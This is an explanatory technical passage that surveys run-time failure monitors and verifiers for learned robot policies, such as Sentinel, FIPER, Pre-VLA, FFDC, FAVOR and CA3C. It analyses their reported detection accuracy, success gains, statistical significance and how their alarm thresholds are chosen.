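A chunk that was right when the policy generated it can become wrong during execution if a grasp slips or someone moves the cup. A run-time monitor is a program that computes a score while the robot works and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The controller can then stop, call the policy again or ask a person for help. The monitors that need the least computation use only the commands. Others also use the camera image, the policy's predicted future, or futures that a world model generates for several candidate chunks.

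### What the commands alone reveal

The most common check in deployment software is a speed limit, according to *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026). Gupta tested in simulation whether exceeding such a limit predicts task failure. VQ-BeT, a policy that picks motions from a learned list, and a diffusion policy ran on Push-T. ACT, which outputs continuous chunks, passed a cube between two arms with 14 joints in total. The table gives each signal's AUC for telling failed runs from successful ones, where guessing scores 0.5.

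| Signal | VQ-BeT | Diffusion policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Similarity of successive movements | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Reversals of direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Speed violations barely predict failure for the diffusion policy and ACT. The diffusion policy even broke the limit slightly more often in successful runs, which Gupta attributes to larger, more confident movements. A speed limit is still useful for protecting people and motors.

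Jerk helps predict failure for VQ-BeT because the motion becomes abrupt when the policy jumps from one entry in its list to another. Diffusion sampling smooths such jumps, so a jerk monitor developed on VQ-BeT would not work on the diffusion policy. Frequent reversals predicted failure for all three policies, probably because they show the robot wavering between actions.

These AUCs come from 100 runs each for the first two policies and 50 for ACT, which had a different task, so the task may explain some of the differences. Gupta also computed each signal over the whole run. A robot that has already dropped the block may move back and forth until time runs out, so a high AUC doesn't show that the signal would have warned of the failure in time. No monitor of this type can catch a smooth, confident movement towards the wrong object.

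### Disagreement among sampled chunks

A program can get another signal from a generative policy by sampling several chunks for the same observation and comparing them. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) presents Sentinel, a monitor that compares chunks from successive calls. In the running example, the last eight commands of one chunk and the first eight of the next cover the same eight time steps. Sentinel samples a batch of chunks at each call and measures the statistical distance between that batch and the previous one over these shared steps. It adds up the distances during the run and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold.

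Sentinel has to compare batches of chunks because two single chunks can differ harmlessly. For example, one chunk may pass the cup on the left and the next on the right, even though both batches contain the two routes in equal shares. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also describes Sentinel and calls the link between large distances between batches and later failure a hypothesis.

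The threshold is set so that 95% of successful runs end with a sum below it. Conformal prediction then limits false alarms to 5% of successful runs under the same conditions, but it does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. Because the threshold is based on the total for an entire run, a burst of disagreement in the first few seconds has to be large to set off the alarm.

A policy can produce consistent chunks while steadily putting the cup in the wrong place, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to check from the video whether the task is progressing. With GPT-4o, an answer took 14 seconds on average, long enough for a robot to execute 280 commands at 20 a second. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because such failures are less urgent. Together, the two monitors detected over 97% of failures in their tests with diffusion policies, 18% more than either one alone.

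Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, object that Sentinel's measure also rises when a policy settles on one of several workable options. At one call, half the sampled chunks may go left and half right. By the next call, the arm has moved slightly left and all the new chunks go left, so the distance between the two sets of chunks is large although nothing is wrong.

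The FIPER monitor measures the entropy of the action chunks sampled at one call. It sorts the samples of each command value into bins and checks how many bins they occupy. If four of eight samples lie near $-1$ and four near $+1$, they fill two bins, for an entropy of 1 bit. Eight samples spread evenly between $-1$ and $+1$ could fill eight bins, for 3 bits. Variance would wrongly rank the two clear routes as more uncertain, at 1.0 compared with 0.43 for the even spread.

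FIPER combines entropy with a test for unfamiliar observations. A small network is trained on successful runs to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network. Its error grows on observations unlike those runs, so FIPER uses the error as a score for unfamiliarity. FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores stay high over a short window, so an unfamiliar tablecloth or a brief rise in entropy does not trigger one by itself.

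Requiring both scores to trigger an alarm can't produce more false alarms than using either score alone, but it can miss more failures. If each score caught 90% of failures independently, requiring both would catch 81%. The worst case is a policy that is confident and wrong in an unfamiliar scene, because its entropy stays low. Römer and colleagues report that FIPER was more accurate and raised alarms earlier than existing methods across five simulated and real environments.

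Entropy is zero for a policy that predicts its chunk by regression, such as OpenVLA-OFT. A policy that runs from one fixed noise vector would have to sample extra chunks from random noise just for the monitor.

### Scoring a chunk before the robot moves

Pre-VLA (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a learned verifier that takes as input the instruction, the camera image, the robot's joint state and a candidate chunk of five commands. A large pretrained network turns these into features, which two small networks use to estimate the probability that the chunk is valid and how good it is.

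What "valid" means depends on the training labels. Sun and colleagues take them from a policy that learned LIBERO tasks by reinforcement learning. This training also produces a critic, a network $V$ that estimates how much reward the robot will still collect from a given situation. The advantage of a chunk is the reward it brings plus the change in the critic's estimate:

$$A = \sum_{i=0}^{4}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^5 H\,V(x_{t+5}) - V(x_t)$$

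Here $r$ is the reward at each step, and $\gamma = 0.99$ discounts later rewards. $H$ is normally 1 but becomes 0 if the robot collides or drops the object during the chunk, which removes all credit for the future. If such a failure comes $n$ steps after the chunk, for $n$ up to 20, the chunk loses another $e^{-n/3}$. This penalty is 1 for an immediate failure and 0.14 for a failure after six steps.

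The last step rescales the advantages within each task and labels a chunk valid if its advantage is no more than 0.21 standard deviations below the average. About 95% of the 1.28 million chunks count as valid. The label therefore means only that the chunk is not clearly worse than usual for its task by the critic's estimate, which does not establish that it is safe.

In Pre-VLA, the controller accepts a chunk if its estimated probability of being valid is at least 0.275. Otherwise it samples another from the policy, up to five in all. If all five fail, it executes the one with the best predicted advantage. The check is off for the first 20 steps of a run. Pre-VLA thus improves the choice between chunks but, unlike a safety filter, never stops the robot from acting.

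It raised the average success of the policy RynnVLA-002 on LIBERO from 30.8% to 37.6%, with 10,000 runs in each of four groups of tasks. Picking a chunk at random from five candidates did not consistently help, so the improvement comes from the score, not the extra sampling. The base policy was unusually weak, with 1.1% success in one group. On six tasks that the policy already did well, success rose from 86.5% to 90.7%.

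On test data, the verifier passed 2.0% of invalid chunks and rejected 4.9% of valid ones. The other reported figures imply that about 11% of the test chunks were invalid, not the stated 20%. The gain may have been only seven points despite these low error rates because the rates measure agreement with the critic, and because even a good verifier can't help when all five of the policy's candidates are bad.

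Each check takes about 184 milliseconds. With resampling, the average time per decision rose from 614 to 1,098 milliseconds. At 20 commands a second, five commands last only 250 milliseconds, so a real robot would spend most of its time waiting.

### Comparing the predicted future with the camera image

Checking a chunk before it runs can't detect a grasp that slips halfway through. A world action model has already predicted what the cameras should show at that point, so a monitor can compare that prediction with the latest image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *When to Trust Imagination* with FFDC, a learned verifier they add to the world action model Motus.

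FFDC works on tokens, the lists of numbers in which a transformer represents pieces of an image, a command or a sentence. Its input consists of

- the tokens of the instruction,
- the predicted images for the steps just executed and the steps to come,
- the latest real camera image,
- the commands still to be executed.

The verifier outputs a score between 0 and 1. The robot continues if the score is at least 0.5, and otherwise discards the rest of the chunk and calls Motus again. When the verifier processes a predicted image, it can use commands only up to that image's point in time, which keeps each image matched to the commands that should lead to it.

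When Motus generates a chunk, it computes everything a later check needs except the encoding of the real image, and the program stores the results. Each check then only has to encode one new image, so it takes 0.015 seconds. SGAC, an earlier method, generates a new chunk and compares it with the old one, which takes 1.9 seconds. Comparing pixels takes 1.16 seconds because the program must first turn the predicted tokens into images.

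Wang and colleagues take their training examples of valid chunks from demonstrations and a few successful runs. For invalid chunks, they use a few failed runs and good demonstrations whose commands they corrupt by swapping commands, reversing the gripper's opening and closing, adding noise to the second half, or shrinking the movements at the end. These changes leave the scene as it was, so the verifier can learn what a slipping cup looks like only from the few failed runs.

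### How much the verifier adds to a longer chunk

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 50 RoboTwin tasks with randomized scenes, running each task 100 times. The table compares it with fixed chunk lengths. The first row is the original Motus, and the others use a version trained on chunks of up to 64 commands.

| Commands executed per call | Success, all 50 tasks | Success, five hard tasks | Calls per run | Time per run |
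|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, original Motus | 85.66% | 54.2% | 5.47 | 24.5 s |
| 16 | 83.76% | 67.4% | 4.76 | 22.0 s |
| 32 | 86.94% | 71.6% | 2.67 | 16.5 s |
| 48 | 86.14% | 65.0% | 1.81 | 14.4 s |
| 64 | 87.40% | 74.0% | 1.68 | 13.7 s |
| Up to 64, with FFDC | 88.20% | 76.4% | 1.69 | 16.2 s |

The paper's main result is a gain of 2.54 percentage points over the original Motus. The retrained model gains 1.74 points with fixed chunks of 64 commands and no verifier. The verifier accounts for the other 0.80 points, just under a third of the total.

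Those 0.80 points are 40 extra successes in 5,000 runs. The standard error of the difference is about 0.65 points, so chance would produce a gap of 0.80 points or more about one time in five. In scenes without randomization, the verifier's advantage over 64-command chunks was 1.44 points (88.90% against 87.46%), and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 40. The verifier probably helps a little in simulation, but the test in randomized scenes does not establish this by itself.

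Most of the gain on the five hard tasks also came from longer training and longer chunks, which account for 19.8 of the 22.2 points by which success rose over the original Motus. Wang and colleagues picked these tasks because the original Motus did badly on them, which tends to exaggerate any gain over it.

The verifier's advantage is clearer on a real two-armed robot. Across six tasks, the success rate was 75.0% with FFDC, 61.7% with fixed chunks of 64 actions and 65.8% with the original 16. If each task had 20 trials, as the percentages suggest, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between FFDC and the 64-action chunks about one time in 40. It makes sense that a verifier helps more on a real robot, since real motors and objects stray further from the plan than simulated ones.

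On the hard tasks, the robot succeeded in 71.6% of runs when FFDC ran without the predicted images, 72.4% without the real image and 73.4% without the commands. All three rates are below the 74.0% achieved with no verifier. With 500 runs per version, none of these differences is clearly beyond chance, so the experiment can't show whether FFDC works by comparing prediction with reality.

In a separate analysis of about 2,000 runs, the score separated failed from successful runs with an AUC of 0.786. When FFDC signaled that a new chunk was needed, matching runs that continued anyway failed 77.8% of the time. When it signaled to continue, they failed 31.6% of the time. This sample must have had a much higher failure rate than the benchmark, where 64-command chunks fail in 13% of runs. Even so, a signal to continue was far from a guarantee of success.

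### Why detecting a failure does not repair it

FAVOR has a much better detector but only a small effect on success. Qin, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, use a policy that first predicts images and then infers the commands. They keep the predicted image for every fourth command as an "anchor". A pretrained image network encodes the anchor and the real image, and the verifier compares them region by region. The verifier also uses the executed commands and earlier comparisons from the same chunk.

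The verifier's training starts in a simulator. The program executes a chunk twice from the same state, once as planned and once with noisy or rescaled arm commands, and marks where the two runs diverge. The verifier then learns from complete runs for which only the outcome is known.

On LIBERO, the detector reached an AUC of 0.992. With a threshold that allowed alarms in 5% of successful calibration runs, it caught 97.1% of failures. Simple pixel error had an AUC of 0.956 but caught only 67.6% of failures at the same setting. These percentages are consistent with a test of 34 failed runs, of which the detector caught 33. If so, the exact 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would be 85% to 99.9%.

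Success on LIBERO nevertheless rose only from 97.85% to 98.10%, or from 86 failures to 76 in 4,000 runs. On LIBERO-Plus, a harder variant, success rose from 72.60% to 72.98%, or about six more successes in 1,698 runs. Two independent sets of runs could easily differ by this much by chance. If every detected failure on LIBERO had led to a recovery, success would have been about 99.9%.

Part of the explanation is that calling the policy again after an alarm rarely prevents the failure. Doing so removed only three of the 86 failures on LIBERO and none on LIBERO-Plus. The policy has learned from successful demonstrations, so if a bottle has slipped out of the gripper and is lying on its side, neither the future the policy predicts nor the chunk it generates from that state is reliable.

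FAVOR tries to bring the robot back to a familiar state. A vision-language model sees the anchor and the current image and writes a short instruction, such as "pick up the orange juice bottle". The policy barely responds to changes in its instruction, so the sampler has to exaggerate their effect:

$$\hat v = v(\varnothing) + \lambda\,\big[v(\ell) - v(\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $v(\ell)$ is the velocity with the new instruction and $v(\varnothing)$ is the velocity with an empty one. In Qin and colleagues' example, the instruction had almost no effect at $\lambda = 1$, and the arm reached for the cup only at $\lambda = 5$.

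Timing is another part of the explanation. The AUC uses the highest score in the whole run, so an alarm counts as a success even if it comes after the bottle has rolled off the table. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the score may become high only after an error is irreversible.

False alarms can also undo some of the gain. A 5% alarm rate among the 3,914 successful runs would mean about 196 false alarms, compared with 84 correct ones. If intervening made one in twenty of those successful runs fail, it would add about ten failures, as many as FAVOR removed overall.

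### Disagreement among imagined futures

Before the robot starts a chunk, CA3C determines how much of it to execute. *Commit While Futures Agree* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces CA3C, argues that differences between commands matter less than differences between their consequences. Quite different paths through empty space may end in the same grasp, but a slight change to a push may knock over a block that would otherwise have stayed upright.

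1. The policy draws three candidate chunks.
2. A separate world model predicts the future latents for each one. It uses the same noise for all three, so any difference between the futures comes from the commands.
3. For each future step $k$, the program computes

$$U_k = \frac{D_k}{M_k}$$

where $D_k$ is the mean squared distance of the three futures from their average and $M_k$ is their mean squared distance from the present scene. $U_k$ is thus the share of the predicted change on which the candidates disagree.

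4. The program looks for a point where $U_k$ begins to rise faster, and executes the commands up to that point. It takes them from the candidate whose future is closest to the other two.

If a single number describes the scene and starts at 0, predicted futures of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 give a disagreement of 0.2%, while futures of $-1$, 1 and 1 give 89%. The second case could be a cup with a safe route on either side, so high disagreement on this measure, too, can reflect a choice of route rather than danger.

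CA3C looks for a bend in the curve of $U_k$ instead of using a fixed threshold. It fits the curve once with a straight line and once with a line that bends upwards, and accepts the bend only if the better fit justifies the extra complexity. For a chunk of ten commands, the bend must reduce the squared error by at least 37%. This avoids choosing a threshold for each task. But if the futures disagree strongly from the first step and the disagreement grows steadily, CA3C finds no bend, and the robot executes the whole chunk despite the disagreement.

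With π0.5 on 24 LIBERO-Plus tasks, CA3C raised success from 88.1% to 93.5%. As with FFDC, executing a longer fixed chunk achieves most of this gain. The base policy executed five commands per call. In a smaller test, executing eight or ten gave 92.9%, and the remaining 0.6 points could easily be due to chance with 240 to 480 runs. CA3C chose to execute all ten commands in 68% of its decisions. Choosing how many commands to execute without also selecting the candidate gave 91.3%, less than executing eight every time.

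The gain was much larger for GR00T, from 45.8% to 79.0%, but the comparison with other fixed horizons used only π0.5. On a real robot, success rose from 67% to 72% in 100 runs. Tests of an adaptive method should therefore start by finding the best fixed horizon for the same policy.

Li and colleagues state that disagreement among the predicted futures is not a calibrated estimate of the world model's error. If the model predicts the same successful lift regardless of the commands, all three futures agree and the robot commits to the full chunk.

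### Choosing the threshold

Most of these monitors need a threshold, and lowering it reduces missed failures but increases false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and scores are normally distributed with mean 0 for successful runs, mean 2 for failed runs, and standard deviation 1 for both. The AUC is then 0.92.

| Alarm if score exceeds | False alarms | Failures caught | Failures missed | Share of alarms that are correct |
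|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 343 | 47 | 3 | 12% |
| 1.00 | 151 | 42 | 8 | 22% |
| 1.64 | 48 | 32 | 18 | 40% |
| 2.33 | 10 | 19 | 31 | 66% |

The best row depends on how bad each kind of error is. Assuming every correct alarm prevents the failure, a threshold of 1.64 is best if a missed failure is as bad as five false alarms, and 1.00 is better if it is as bad as 20. FAVOR's results show how optimistic that assumption can be. If alarms rarely lead to a recovery, they prevent few failures, so false alarms should count for more when choosing the threshold.

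The table also depends on the failure rate. If the policy improves until only ten of 1,000 runs fail, the threshold of 1.64 still produces about 50 false alarms but catches only six failures. Nearly nine in ten alarms are then false, and an operator may start to ignore them.

The chance of a false alarm grows over a run, just as the chance of a chunk failure does. With 50 independent checks and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, 39% of successful runs will have at least one false alarm. Sentinel and FIPER avoid this by calibrating on complete runs. False alarms are a minor problem for Pre-VLA, because each one only adds the time needed to draw another chunk.

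Sentinel and FIPER set their thresholds using successful runs, which are easy to collect but can't show how often a monitor misses failures. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most 5% of failures, a developer needs 59 failed runs, and the monitor has to catch them all. FAVOR's base policy fails so rarely on LIBERO that collecting 59 failures would take about 2,700 runs.

FFDC's threshold had little effect. On the hard tasks, success was 74.6% at 0.25, 76.4% at 0.5 and 75.2% at 0.75, with almost the same number of calls, probably because most scores lie close to 0 or 1. This makes the system easy to set up, but adjusting the threshold within this range won't make the robot more cautious.

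### Why a score is not a certificate

A learned verifier catches only failures that resemble the training examples its designers chose. FFDC learned from swapped, reversed, noisy and shortened commands, and FAVOR's verifier started with noisy and rescaled ones. Neither set includes an object slipping from the robot's grip, such as a wet glass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their examples may not cover the full range of real deviations.

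The verifier may also share the policy's mistakes, just as a predicted future can. FFDC reads tokens the policy computed. FAVOR has a separate image network, but it still compares the scene with a future the policy predicted.

Calibration doesn't carry over to new scenes either. Qin and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 on LIBERO but 0.9 on LIBERO-Plus, which has the same tasks in different scenes. Nobody is there to adjust the threshold when a robot moves from one room to another.

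A correct alarm helps only if the robot has a safe response. FFDC responds by calling the same policy that has just gone wrong, and stopping can also do harm, as when the robot is halfway through pouring boiling water. Near people, PACS solves this problem by checking a braking manoeuvre before each piece of motion. A monitor could trigger that manoeuvre earlier, but the guarantee would still come from the braking check and would hold even if the monitor never raised an alarm.
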